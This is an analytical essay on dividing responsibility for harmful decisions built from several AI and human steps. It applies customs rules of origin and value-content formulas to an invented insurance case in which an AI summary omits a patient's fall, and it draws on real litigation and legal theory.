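# Attributing responsibility for decisions shaped partly by AI at many stages

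## The problem of many partial AI contributions, with a worked case

Attributing responsibility for an AI-assisted decision means working out who answers for it, and for how much, when it harms someone. Organisations faced this question about shared decisions before they used AI. In an insurance office or a town hall, one AI system may summarise a file, another may predict or rank, and a third may draft the letter, while employees check and edit between these steps and one of them signs. An AI contribution is anything an AI system adds to, removes from or changes in the material on which the decision is based. Each contribution can be modest, and each person can have done roughly what the job required, yet the result can still be a bad decision that no single step explains.

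### Where AI enters a decision

AI can enter a health insurance decision at many points. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that 84% of the 93 large US health insurers in a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners used AI for some operational purpose. The share using it to help refuse treatment may be much lower. Clinicians outside the insurer also use AI to write summaries of patient visits. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes how these summaries pass automatically into the electronic health record and on into other organisations' systems. An insurer's own software may therefore process a file that other software has partly written.

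Information omitted at an early stage can be hard to notice later. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* recounts the complaint of a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary read well and listed the new drugs, but it did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. The complaint was a single post on a medical forum, so it shows that such omissions happen but not how often. Later readers plausibly miss them because they can query a wrong sentence when they see it, but can query a missing one only if they already know what should be there.

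The position of an AI contribution in the workflow matters as much as its content. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. From interviews with recruiters, managers and the tool's provider, the researchers modelled three ways to install it:

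- In the lightest version the tool takes in applications and removes candidates who lack mandatory qualifications. Recruiters and the hiring manager still score everyone else themselves.
- In the middle version the tool's ranking replaces those human scores, and the staff who meet to draw up a shortlist work from the ranking.
- In the fullest version there is no such meeting. Candidates below a cut-off drop out without any human assessor having seen them.

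The hiring manager makes the final choice in all three versions, so the municipality could give the same name each time if asked who decided. That answer would be much less informative in the third version than in the first, because there the manager can only choose among candidates who made it through the ranking. Brännström and colleagues expect the ranking to anchor discussion in the middle version too, since accepting it takes no effort and overriding it means going through each candidate's detailed scores. This is a prediction, because the municipality had not yet installed anything. The purely human process was already hard to explain, since the shortlisting meeting kept no formal record of its reasons, and AI would have complicated it further.

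The wording of the final document also doesn't show who shaped it. Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a person may write every sentence of a text whose central angle came from an AI system, or may plan a text and let the system write most of it. Ye worries about "unowned judgment", a conclusion that AI has shaped and that no person or institution is prepared to defend. A good record of who contributed what helps, but on Ye's account it is only evidence. Someone still has to decide what each contributor owed to the people affected.

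The contributors include firms that never see the case. The developer is the firm that makes an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a risk can arise from the way several firms' technologies interact, so it can stay hidden until the system is in use. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are sensible, but they can assign responsibility to different parties. A developer may know most about a model's typical errors while the deployer controls where the model is used, and an employee may be the only one who has the original file.

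### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several different questions, and the answer to each can be a different person. Porter, Ryan and colleagues separate these questions in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Four of the resulting ideas matter most for decisions with many contributors.

Causal responsibility is the extent to which a person's or system's behaviour made a difference to the outcome, regardless of blame, and an AI tool can have it. Porter and colleagues set a threshold that an actor meets by being a cause of the outcome, however minor. This threshold is enough for deciding whom to investigate, but not for dividing a loss, because two causes can both meet it and still differ greatly in how much they contributed.

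Moral responsibility concerns whether it is fair to ask someone to justify what happened. According to Porter and colleagues, the person must have been a cause of it, had a practical choice, and been able to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care people can expect from one another. Suppose an employer gives a reviewer no time to open the original files. The reviewer is a cause of any error that gets through, but may have had little choice.

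Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it. This narrower sense is more useful here than deserving blame, which is what some philosophers mean by the word, because a person can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, makes a similar distinction between contributing to an outcome and having to answer for it. He argues that the people who contribute should be the ones who answer, since otherwise the incentives fall on people who could not have changed the result. In practice, they are often different people. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for the contributors often stops there.

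Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a resulting harm of the kind the duty covers. Liability can extend beyond the person at fault, as when an employer must pay for an employee's wrong, but it can also miss people who contributed. After an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty and was the only one held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues note that investigators had also documented engineering failures, but prosecutors did not charge the company.

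An AI system can cause harm and can have a task, but it cannot owe compensation, because no legal system recognises it as a legal person. The dominant view in philosophy is that it is not a moral agent either. This is a problem for any attempt to divide responsibility by contribution. If AI causes 40% of a harm, either some person or organisation pays that share of the compensation or the injured person does not receive it.

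### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Political theorists encountered the difficulty of assigning responsibility for divided work long before AI. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of a 1980 article, Thompson (2004) observes that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that "it is difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Porter and colleagues, who also cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on accountability in computing, regard AI as an especially bad case of this problem because so many actors influence how a system behaves.

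Thompson accepts legal and financial sanctions against organisations but rejects holding only the organisation responsible. That would make its members either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Reform also depends on individual officials to carry it out. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 avoided judging individuals, and Thompson thinks its report therefore gave little guidance about which offices needed redesigning.

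Thompson's remedy starts by describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but somebody may well have skipped a standard precaution while drilling. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse, since competent officials should expect common kinds of error even when they cannot foresee a particular one. Thompson acknowledges that after every individual has received a fair share of blame, the harm may still exceed the sum of the faults. For that remainder, Thompson proposes giving named people the duty to monitor how the organisation works, so that someone is responsible for the next failure. This helps with prevention but does little for the person whom the first failure injured.

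Thompson holds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of compensation. A person's percentage of fault therefore does not automatically determine their share of the compensation.

The problem of many hands involves too many candidates for responsibility, whereas a responsibility gap may leave no one who qualifies. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among suitable alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator, who answers for the consequences if the machine works as specified. If it does not, the manufacturer answers for them. Machines that learn during use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive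 waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting and the loss of a large sum. The manufacturer could not have predicted the lift's behaviour because it had adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic.

This gap is probably narrower in an office where people check AI output than it is in the lift. Matthias rejects the suggestion that a human expert should verify every machine diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because such machines are meant for places without experts. In the workflows discussed here, the expert is present, and the dispute is about whether checking gives that expert real control. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. This concession matters more than its placement suggests, because it moves the question from one unpredictable output to the decision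 to put the machine into service, which people do control.

Liability can exist even when nobody controlled the particular error. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, though nobody at City Hall had written that answer. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports on a Harvard group that would hold the company or agency behind such a chatbot responsible for correcting its mistakes and compensating anyone harmed. The group expects more difficulty when one AI agent delegates work to thousands of others, because no human can easily reconstruct the chain of delegation.

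### A comparison from customs law

Customs authorities face a similar problem. A car may contain parts from a dozen countries, yet the tariff often depends on naming one country of origin, which is determined under customs rules called rules of origin. Congressional Research Service's *Rules of Origin* (2026) describes the main approaches in US practice. Some rules assign origin to the place where processing last turned the inputs into a new product, while others require a minimum percentage of the product's value to come from a region, such as the 75% that the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada sets for cars. The comparison is attractive because these rules produce definite answers about mixed products, and because officials and traders have long experience of applying and evading them. But it may also mislead, because tariff rules serve trade policy. There is no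 guarantee that the country chosen under them did most to make the product, let alone that it would be fair to make that country pay for a defect.

### The worked case

The nearest real dispute is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a class action that families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken a leg and an ankle, and the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the disputed tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others to project how many days of care the patient should need. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists breach of contract and bad faith among the plaintiffs' claims.

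The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of challenged denials that the insurer or a later reviewer reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the rate can't be applied to denials in general. Potter's account of a management target is more revealing about who decided. According to Potter, internal documents show that the subsidiary behind the tool set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, part of the decision was made through a target that appears in no patient's file. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the insurer to hand over extensive documents about its AI-driven claims process.

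The following case is invented because real litigation leaves too many facts in dispute for comparing methods. An insurer, the deployer, pays for a patient's stay in a rehabilitation clinic, then stops paying in a process with three steps.

1. An AI tool summarises the medical file and omits a recent fall. A nurse checks and completes the summary, but the fall remains missing.
2. A second AI tool predicts that 14 days of care suffice. A physician writes the assessment.
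3. AI drafts the decision. A supervisor edits it and signs it. This is the sign-off, the act by which a named person approves a decision before it takes effect.

The patient goes home on day 14 and suffers an injury that causes a loss of 100,000 euros. The case does not specify whether the physician would have written a different assessment after reading about the fall, or whether a longer stay would have prevented the injury. Any method that depends on either point requires an added assumption.

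The costs in the table are what the insurer would have paid a person to do the work, so the AI figure does not depend on the price of the software.

| Step | AI contribution | Human work | AI, euros | Human, euros |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Summary | Summarises the file, omits the fall | Nurse checks and completes | 40 | 60 |
| 2. Assessment | Predicts that 14 days suffice | Physician writes the assessment | 50 | 50 |
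| 3. Decision | Drafts the decision | Supervisor edits and signs | 60 | 40 |

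## Origin tests that name the step where a decision was made

The customs rule of substantial transformation assigns a product to the place where processing last turned its inputs into something new. One could try the rule on the insurer's decision by treating the three steps as countries and the patient's file as the raw material. The test would then be to look for the step where the file became a decision and ask whether AI or a person made that change.

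### What counts as making something new

Under Article 60(2) of the EU's customs code, goods made in more than one country originate where they underwent their "last, substantial, economically-justified processing or working". The work must take place in a business equipped for it and must either result in a new product or be an important stage in making one.

The word "last" matters when two countries each transformed the goods substantially. The later one is then the country of origin, even if the earlier one did more. A country that only handled the goods at the end does not qualify, because its work must also be substantial.

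In *Gesellschaft für Überseehandel v Handelskammer Hamburg* (1977), the EU's top court held that a process is "substantial" only if it gives the product properties and a composition of its own, which it did not have before. The European Commission's *Guidance on Non-Preferential Rules of Origin* (2022) quotes this test and the court's later refinements. Changing how a product is presented does not count unless its qualities also change significantly. For goods assembled from parts, the stage that counts is the one at which the use of the parts becomes definite and the goods get their specific qualities.

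Article 60(2) lists "new product" and "important stage" as alternatives, so a step can confer origin without finishing the product. This matters for office work, where the most important judgement often comes before the final document. The article does not define how important a stage must be.

US customs officials look for a product with a new name, character and use. No general statute sets out this test, and the Congressional Research Service notes that officials decide most cases individually. The customs agency tried to standardise the rules in 2008, but dropped the plan after objections about the cost of complying.

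An early claim failed the test in *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Ass'n v. United States* (1908). The brewer had imported hand-cut corks from Spain, used them in bottles of beer for export, and claimed back $27,000 in import duty, arguing that it had manufactured a new article from them. Its workers sorted the corks by size, branded them, blew out the dust and worms, washed and steamed them, and sealed their pores in a bath of glycerin and alcohol mixed in secret proportions. Without this treatment, the gas would have escaped and the beer would have tasted of cork. The US Supreme Court still refused the refund because the treated corks were still corks, and "every change is not manufacture".

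Work can therefore be essential to a good result and still not confer origin. This is a reason for caution in applying the test to AI output, because much of the human work on that output is of this kind. For example, a nurse who corrects an AI-generated summary makes it safer to rely on but doesn't turn it into something else.

*Data General v. United States* (1982) had the opposite outcome. According to Faegre Drinker's *CBP Issues Guidance on Country of Origin*, the court held that programming a memory chip substantially transformed it. Programming changed the pattern of the chip's interconnections and so gave the chip its "essence".

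The result can also depend on how finely a court divides the product. In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the US Court of International Trade held that assembling a flashlight in the United States did not make it American. Barnes Richardson, a law firm, explains that the court examined about 50 imported components one by one and found that each, including the lens, had kept its own name and character. The court might have ruled differently if it had compared the loose parts with the finished flashlight. Lawyers still dispute which comparison is correct.

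### Work that never confers origin

EU law treats some work, called minimal operations, as too slight ever to confer origin. The list in Article 34 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/2446* (2015) includes sorting, sifting, washing, packing, labelling and simple assembly, as well as any combination of them. The Commission adds in its guidance that inspection, testing and quality control never count as processing. It gives the example of a firm in country A that boxes tools from country B as a set. The set falls under a different customs heading from the loose tools, which would normally be enough to change its origin, but it still originates in B.

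Approving a draft without changes looks very similar. A supervisor who reads and signs it has inspected it, and the signature resembles a label on finished goods. On this view, a second or third approver makes no difference, because several minimal operations in a row are still minimal.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because a label doesn't change the goods, whereas a draft has no effect on the patient until someone signs it, and then the payments stop. A legislator could reasonably attach duties to the signature for that reason alone, even if the person signing contributed nothing to the content.

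The requirement that processing be "economically justified" is aimed at work that a firm does mainly to escape a trade measure. The leading example is Harley-Davidson. In June 2018, in response to US tariffs on steel and aluminium, the EU raised its duty on large American motorcycles from 6% to 31%, with a further rise to 56% due by June 2021. Three days after the first increase took effect, the company told its shareholders in a public filing that it would move production for the EU market out of the US "to avoid the tariff burden". It chose its factory in Thailand, and Belgian customs accepted the motorcycles as Thai. The Commission told Belgium to revoke those decisions, despite opposition from four member states.

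The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in *Harley-Davidson Europe and Neovia Logistics Services International v Commission* (2023). It was enough that avoiding the duty was the company's main purpose, even if it had others. Because the announcement had followed the duty so closely, the company had to prove that it had other reasons at the time. The explanations it put together months later for Belgian customs were not enough. The judges also gave no weight to the argument that production in Thailand was real and substantial. The Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in November 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *Court of Justice Rules on Harley-Davidson Relocation Appeal* (2024).

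An organisation can do something similar with a human reviewer. Suppose a rule covers only decisions that software makes alone, and an insurer responds by paying an employee to click "approve" on each one. A regulator who followed the Harley-Davidson judgment would look at when the insurer created the post and what its managers wrote about it at the time, and would discount reasons that appeared only after a complaint. It would then be up to the insurer to show that it had wanted a reviewer for some other purpose. (Where a rule actually requires a human reviewer, hiring one is simply compliance.)

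However, the court's indifference to whether production was real should not carry over to reviews of AI predictions. The EU wanted its duty to have an economic effect, and a genuine factory in Thailand would have defeated that aim as thoroughly as a sham one. A genuine review, by contrast, gives the patient the protection the rule was presumably meant to provide. If an employee hired for cynical reasons opens the original files and overturns bad predictions, that work should count. If it didn't, the insurer would have no reason to let the employee do it properly.

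### De Cooman's proposal for mixed human and AI work

In *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion of the art market* (2025), the legal scholar Jerome De Cooman proposes using the customs test for works that people make with AI. The argument starts from the art trade, where buyers cannot tell human work from AI work by looking at it. If they value human work more, sellers have a reason to hide their use of AI. Buyers will then pay less for all art, and artists who work without AI may give up. The evidence for a price difference is fairly thin. It consists mainly of five auctions, which De Cooman acknowledges cannot establish a trend, and an experiment on how people perceive AI art.

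A label for any work that involved AI would be too crude, because it would cover a picture made from a one-sentence prompt as well as one that took hundreds of detailed instructions. It would also cover work that artists only slightly edited with AI. De Cooman would therefore call a work human-made only if the human input was substantial compared with the machine's. Merely sorting, classifying or assembling AI output probably would not be enough, since customs law treats those activities as minimal. De Cooman suggests that the test could be what percentage of the work's value a person added.

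The point about sorting fits goods better than decisions. Sorting corks does not change them. But suppose an AI system drafts three letters, one extending a patient's care, one shortening it and one ending it, and an employee picks the third. Formally, the employee has only sorted AI output, but the choice determined what happened to the patient. De Cooman's paper also discusses an EU copyright ruling that is in tension with the point about sorting. In that case, the court accepted that a portrait photographer can leave a personal mark on the work when selecting among the shots. Selection from real alternatives should therefore count as substantial, at least where the person could have chosen differently and had the information to do so.

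The proposal also depends on treating AI as a country, but AI could equally be seen as a machine. Customs officers ignore the origin of machines and tools, so a shirt sewn in Portugal on a Japanese machine is Portuguese. If AI is a tool, all three steps in the worked case are purely human and there is no question of origin to settle. European Commission guidance offers a way to draw the line, since it exempts only tools and other inputs that do not end up in the product. The software that stores the patient's file would count as a tool. The AI summary would not, because its sentences go into the file and later readers rely on them. On this reasoning it is fair to treat an AI contribution as material with its own origin.

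De Cooman's quotation of Article 60(2) omits the requirement that the work take place in a business equipped for the purpose. Of the article's elements, this one may apply best to offices. A reviewer who has two minutes per case and no access to the original file is not equipped to transform a decision, even if the job description includes that task.

An earlier version of the proposal, *When Art Becomes a Lemon* (De Cooman, 2023), accepts that origin rules are binary and that this may be wrong for work that mixes human and machine contributions. It suggests a ladder instead, running from fully machine-made through low, medium and high human input to fully human. The ladder describes mixed work more accurately, but it gives up the single answer that made the customs rule attractive. It also measures how much people did without identifying which of them did it, and the insurer's process involves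 three people.

### The worked case under the test

The EU and US versions agree about the middle step and can disagree about the others.

| Step | What changes | New under the EU test? | New under the US test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary | The file becomes a summary | Probably not, since it presents the same facts more briefly | Unclear: it has a new name but much the same use |
| 2. Assessment | The summary becomes an assessment | Yes, since facts become a judgement about care | Yes |
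| 3. Decision | The assessment becomes a decision | Only if the substance changes | Probably, since the document now stops payment |

The summary is a borderline case partly because the US formula is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service gives it as a new name, character *and* use, while Barnes Richardson gives it with "or". A new name might be enough to make the summary a new product under the "or" version, but almost certainly not under the "and" version.

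Step 2 is the strongest candidate because it turns the insurer's list of diagnoses and events into an opinion that 14 days of care are enough. No such opinion was in the file, so in the EU court's terms, the material has acquired a property of its own.

Whether the decision was made at step 3 depends on what the supervisor did. If the supervisor weighed the assessment and could have reached a different result, the decision was made there. If the edits only improved the wording, the decision was made at step 2 under the EU test, because better wording only changes the presentation. Under the US test, the answer could still be step 3, since the letter has a use that the assessment lacked. The flashlight dispute recurs here in another form. Someone comparing the documents piece by piece will find the same "14 days" in the prediction, the assessment and the letter, and may conclude that nothing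 new emerged after the prediction.

Choosing a step does not show whether the decision was human, because each of the insurer's steps mixes AI and human work, without the clear borders that countries have. At step 2, the AI tool supplied a numerical prediction and the physician wrote the assessment. If the physician examined the evidence and used the prediction as one of several considerations, the physician made the last substantial change. If the physician took the prediction as given and put it into medical language, the prediction was the last substantial change, and the origin is AI. The invented case does not specify which happened, and a real investigator might not be able to tell either. Some critics doubt that human and AI inputs can be separated at all.

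### An error from an earlier step

Every version of the test points to step 2 or step 3. But the record of the fall was lost at step 1, so the physician and the supervisor worked from a file that was already wrong.

This result follows from the test itself. The word "last" draws attention away from early steps whenever a later one was substantial. Requiring new properties makes this worse, because an omission adds nothing to the material. Customs law treats the removal of dust or damaged parts as minimal, so a summary that drops a fact is less likely to count as a transformation than one that adds an interpretation. The test also leaves out the nurse's check, because quality control never counts as processing, even though the check was the best chance to catch the error before it spread.

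US customs rulings on software show the same effect in practice. International Trade Today's *CBP US Is Country of Origin for Unifyia Platform Software* (2025) reports on a security program that a company designed in the United States and coded in India. Its American team then compiled the program, converting the programmers' text into a form that a computer can run. US Customs and Border Protection described this conversion as automatic but ruled that it was the last substantial transformation, which made the software American. Perera's *Software comes from the place where it's converted into object code* reports an earlier ruling to the same effect. If the program had a security hole, the investigation would very likely start with the code from India, and hardly anyone would blame the conversion. The agency did not need to consider this, because its task was to decide the software's origin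 for government purchasing.

A defender of the test could reply that it makes sense to focus on people at late steps because they are in the best position to catch everyone else's mistakes. This is fair for errors that remain visible. If the AI tool had predicted four days of care after a double fracture, a competent physician should have objected. But nothing in the summary hinted at the missing fall. The physician could have found it only by going back to the original file, and a physician who must do that every time gains little from the summary. Holding only the people at late steps responsible would also weaken the insurer's incentive to improve the first step.

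Applying the test to the error instead of the decision would repair it only if the investigator already knew which feature of the material caused the harm, and finding that out is the hardest part of the inquiry. In the worked case, looking for the step at which the material first omitted the fall correctly identifies step 1, but it is not even certain that knowing about the fall would have changed the physician's mind.

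### Duties that need one answer

An origin test can still be useful for duties that cannot be divided. The European Commission's *Non-Preferential Rules of Origin* lists trade statistics, public tenders and origin marking among the purposes of the EU's rules, and all of these work best with one country per product. The law therefore always assigns one. If the last processing was minimal, or its main purpose was to avoid a trade measure, the product's origin is the country that supplied most of its materials, by value or weight. Traders care which country is assigned. In the US Court of International Trade's *Slip Op. 22-17* (2022), the manufacturer Cyber Power was fighting to keep the words "Made in Philippines" on goods that customs officers considered Chinese, and had refused to change the marking even after officers detained a shipment.

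A similar question arises with labels for AI output. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial, except where the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. De Cooman points out that the act gives no threshold for "substantially". The own-properties test from customs law could help set one, but it would need adjusting. A summary that omits a fall arguably changes the meaning of the file, but a customs officer would see only a shorter presentation of the same facts.

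It must also be clear who has the duty to give reasons. A patient who asks why the insurer stopped paying should not have to write to three employees and two software firms. The origin test may be a better way to identify the responsible person than the signature. Under the EU version, that person is probably the physician at step 2, who can explain why 14 days seemed enough. A supervisor who edited only the wording could do little more than repeat the assessment. However, the physician could not explain the missing fall, so the duty would have to include finding out what happened at step 1, which would require access to the original file.

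Liability has no similar need for a single answer, because several parties can share a loss. Customs law also allows different answers for different purposes. According to the European Commission, a product can have one origin under the ordinary rules and another under a trade agreement that offers lower duties. Similarly, the insurer's decision could be attributed to the physician for the purpose of giving reasons, while the insurer and the developer of the summary tool pay for the injury.

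## Counting AI's share of the work by value

If several parties are to share the cost of the patient's injury, someone has to decide how much each should pay. Naming the step where the decision was made does not help with that. Customs law also has rules based on value share, the percentage of a product's value that comes from a given source. Such a rule would give a figure for how much of the work behind the insurer's decision AI did. The figure depends heavily on how one counts the AI work inside earlier documents, and on what "value" means for something that nobody sells.

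### The value content formula

Under the US-Mexico-Canada agreement, many goods qualify for lower duties only if enough of their value is North American. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* gives the basic formula:

Regional value content = (TV − VNM) / TV × 100

TV is the transaction value, the price the buyer pays or owes for the good, excluding international shipping costs. VNM is the value of non-originating materials, the parts and ingredients that do not qualify as North American. A pump that sells for $200 and contains $50 of foreign parts therefore has a regional value content of 75%.

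The formula subtracts the foreign materials from the price and counts the rest as regional, so nobody has to add up the North American work. That remainder includes the producer's profit, so charging more for the same pump raises the percentage. A second formula avoids this by replacing the price with net cost, which leaves out profit, marketing, royalties, shipping and some interest. If the pump's net cost is 160 dollars, its regional content is only about 69%.

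To apply the formula to a decision, one would replace TV with the value of all the work and VNM with the value of the AI contributions. The result would be the human share, and the rest would be AI's share.

### Absorption

The formula also needs a rule for parts that contain foreign material. Under the usual rule, absorption (the car industry calls it roll-up), an intermediate product that qualifies as originating counts as wholly originating at the next step.

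*Appendix 1 to the Customs Manual on Preferential Origin* (2024), from Ireland's tax authority, Revenue, reproduces an example from the origin rules that the EU shares with its neighbours. In the example, non-originating materials may make up at most 40% of an engine's ex-works price, which is roughly its price at the factory gate. The manufacturer builds the engine from a steel forging that a forge in the EU made from an imported ingot. Under the rule for forgings, this work is enough to make the forging European, so its whole value counts as European in the engine's calculation, including the value of the imported ingot. This applies whether the forge belongs to the engine factory or to another firm in the EU.

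Suppose the engine sells for 1,000 euros, the ingot cost 100 euros, and the other imported parts cost 350 euros. If the ingot is counted, foreign materials make up 45% of the price and the engine fails. Absorption leaves the ingot out of the count, so the foreign share drops to 35% and the engine passes.

The North American agreement also has absorption, so a part that barely qualifies counts as 100% regional. But a part that fails is not rounded down to zero, and the North American work done on it can still count towards the finished product. Under rules like these, absorption can reduce the foreign share but never increase it.

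### Foreign parts in cars

NAFTA, the predecessor of the current agreement, had a general absorption rule with an exception for cars. According to the International Trade Administration's text (2023), an annex listed certain types of car part. If a listed part came from outside North America, the carmaker had to count it as foreign in the finished car, even if a local supplier had built it into a larger component that qualified as North American. The carmaker used the part's value when the first person in North America took ownership of it, so a part worth $40 at that point still counted as $40 of foreign content after passing through several factories. From 2002, a car needed 62.5% regional content under this count.

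The tracing list prevented absorption from hiding listed parts, but foreign materials not on the list were left out of the sum, so the result depended on how well the list matched what was in a car. A similar list for offices might include AI summaries and predictions but leave out AI drafting, on the grounds that drafting rarely changes the facts. Such a list would need frequent revision as organisations found new uses for AI.

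Besides its 75% rule for cars, the current agreement has separate requirements for core parts, such as engines. Mexico and Canada argued that when a core part qualifies under the special methods for calculating its content, the carmaker can count the whole part as North American when calculating the car's content. In its opening statement to the dispute panel, USTR's *United States* (2022), the US trade office objected that the text did not support this reading, under which carmakers would disregard any foreign content in those parts. The panel ruled for Mexico and Canada in December 2022.

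Such a ruling can move the result a long way. If core parts account for 40% of a car's cost and each is exactly 75% regional, roll-up removes foreign content worth 10% of the whole car. A car that scores 75% may then be only 65% regional by a full count. (These proportions are invented.)

The United States had not complied by February 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group. The US declined to renew the agreement in its current form on 1 July, and Mexico was still waiting for the next round of talks in early November, according to *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Rules of Origin* (2026) by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals. The agreement remains in force. In its July report to Congress, USTR (2026) said it would look for places where stronger car rules could benefit American manufacturers and workers.

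The panel was interpreting a treaty, so its ruling is not evidence that roll-up measures content more accurately. The governments were arguing about how strict the rule should be, and bringing absorption into AI regulation would probably lead to the same argument. Firms that use a lot of AI would favour absorption for the same reason carmakers do.

### The insurer's decision under both counts

Suppose a regulator uses the limit from the engine example and counts a product as human-made if AI's share of the value is at most 40%. The values come from the worked case, which prices AI work as if humans had done it.

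| After step | Value so far, euros | AI counted in full, euros | AI with absorption, euros |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Summary | 100 | 40 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| 2. Assessment | 200 | 90 (45%) | 50 (25%) |
| 3. Decision | 300 | 150 (50%) | 60 (20%) |

The summary just qualifies as human in both counts. In the full count, its 40 euros of AI work carry over to step 2 and bring the assessment to 45%, so neither the assessment nor the decision qualifies as human. With absorption, the whole summary counts as human at step 2, and only the 50 euros for the prediction count as AI work. The assessment then qualifies too, so only the AI drafting counts as AI work at step 3.

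The same decision is therefore half AI by one count and one-fifth AI by the other, and it fails the rule under only one of them. If a court used these figures to divide the 100,000-euro loss, the share attributed to AI would be either 50,000 or 20,000 euros on the same facts.

Absorption also makes the result very sensitive to small changes. If the AI work at step 1 were worth 41 euros instead of 40, and the nurse's work 59, the summary would fail and nothing would be absorbed. The assessment would also fail, and AI's final share would jump from 20% to just over 50%. Yet the insurer could dismiss the supervisor and let AI do all 100 euros' worth of step 3. With absorption, AI's share would be 100 of 300 euros, or 33%, and the decision would still count as human even though no person had read it in its final form.

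The result also depends on where the boundaries between steps are drawn. If the nurse and the physician worked together on a single document, the first product to test would be the assessment, which contains 45% AI work. It would fail, and the final figure would be 50%. A car part usually has a natural boundary because one firm sells it to another, but an insurer can fairly easily split or merge the steps of an office process, and would have an obvious reason to place a checkpoint wherever the AI share was low.

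The North American agreement partly limits this within a single firm. A producer may choose one of its own intermediate products for absorption, but if that product has to meet a value requirement, the producer may not also choose another such product inside it. Under an equivalent rule, an insurer that absorbed the summary could not also absorb the assessment that contains it, so AI's final share would be 110 of 300 euros, or about 37%, which still passes. If the insurer bought the summary and the assessment from outside firms, the limit would not apply and AI's share would be 20% again, even though outsourcing does not seem to make the decision more human.

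The North American formula's VNM includes materials "of undetermined origin", a phrase missing from NAFTA's version, so a producer who cannot show where a part came from has to count it as foreign. This rule is worth copying for AI work. If the insurer had no evidence that the nurse had done anything to the summary, all 100 euros of step 1 would count as AI work, the summary would fail, and AI's share of the decision would be 70%. The rule would give the insurer a good reason to record what its staff do. But a lack of records would not show that AI did the work, so the 70% should not become a share of the compensation without further evidence.

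### What value means for a decision

Customs officers can usually start from a price, but the insurer's decision to end a patient's care has none because it isn't sold. NAFTA required the net cost method for goods without a transaction value. But net cost excludes royalties, which the current agreement defines to include payments for the right to use copyrighted work. A software licence fee is arguably such a payment. If so, the insurer could leave out what it pays for AI, and a process built around AI tools would appear to contain no AI.

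The table applies four other possible measures to the worked case, counting AI in full. The last three rows use additional invented figures: each AI task costs the insurer 1 euro, the staff spend 75 minutes in total and the tools run for 30 seconds, and AI supplies 1,262 of the 1,900 words in the three documents.

| Measure | AI's share | At most 40%? |
|---|---:|---|
| Labour saved | 50% | No |
| Price paid | 2% | Yes |
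| Time spent | 0.7% | Yes |
| Words written | 66% | No |

Price is probably the worst of these measures because, as AI becomes cheaper, organisations have more reason to use it, yet each use adds less to AI's share. An insurer could lower AI's share of its decisions by negotiating a discount from its software supplier, without changing how it treats patients. Time has a similar defect, since a faster model would lower AI's share even if it did the same work.

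A word count has a different weakness because it treats every word as equally important. In the figures above, the physician wrote 498 of the assessment's 500 words and AI contributed the other two, "14 days". The assessment would be 99.6% human on this measure, although AI's two words determined when the payments stopped.

Labour saved, the measure used in the worked case, is a better measure because it gives some idea of how much human work the organisation has replaced, whatever the software costs. But it relies on an estimate of what people would have charged for work they did not do. While nurses still write some summaries by hand, the insurer can check that estimate against real wages. Once they stop, the task has no current wage, and the insurer has an interest in choosing a low figure.

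The North American trade agreement also sets requirements for cars beyond a single value percentage. Some cover steel and aluminium, and another, described by the Congressional Research Service, requires workers earning more than 16 dollars an hour to make 40–45% of a vehicle's content. A rule about regional value alone could not ensure this, because a car can be entirely North American and still come from low-wage factories. The negotiators wanted well-paid work, so they set a wage requirement. A regulator who wants a qualified person to examine each case could likewise require that directly, for instance by setting a minimum time with the original file. A ceiling on AI's share of the value might leave the physician as rushed as before.

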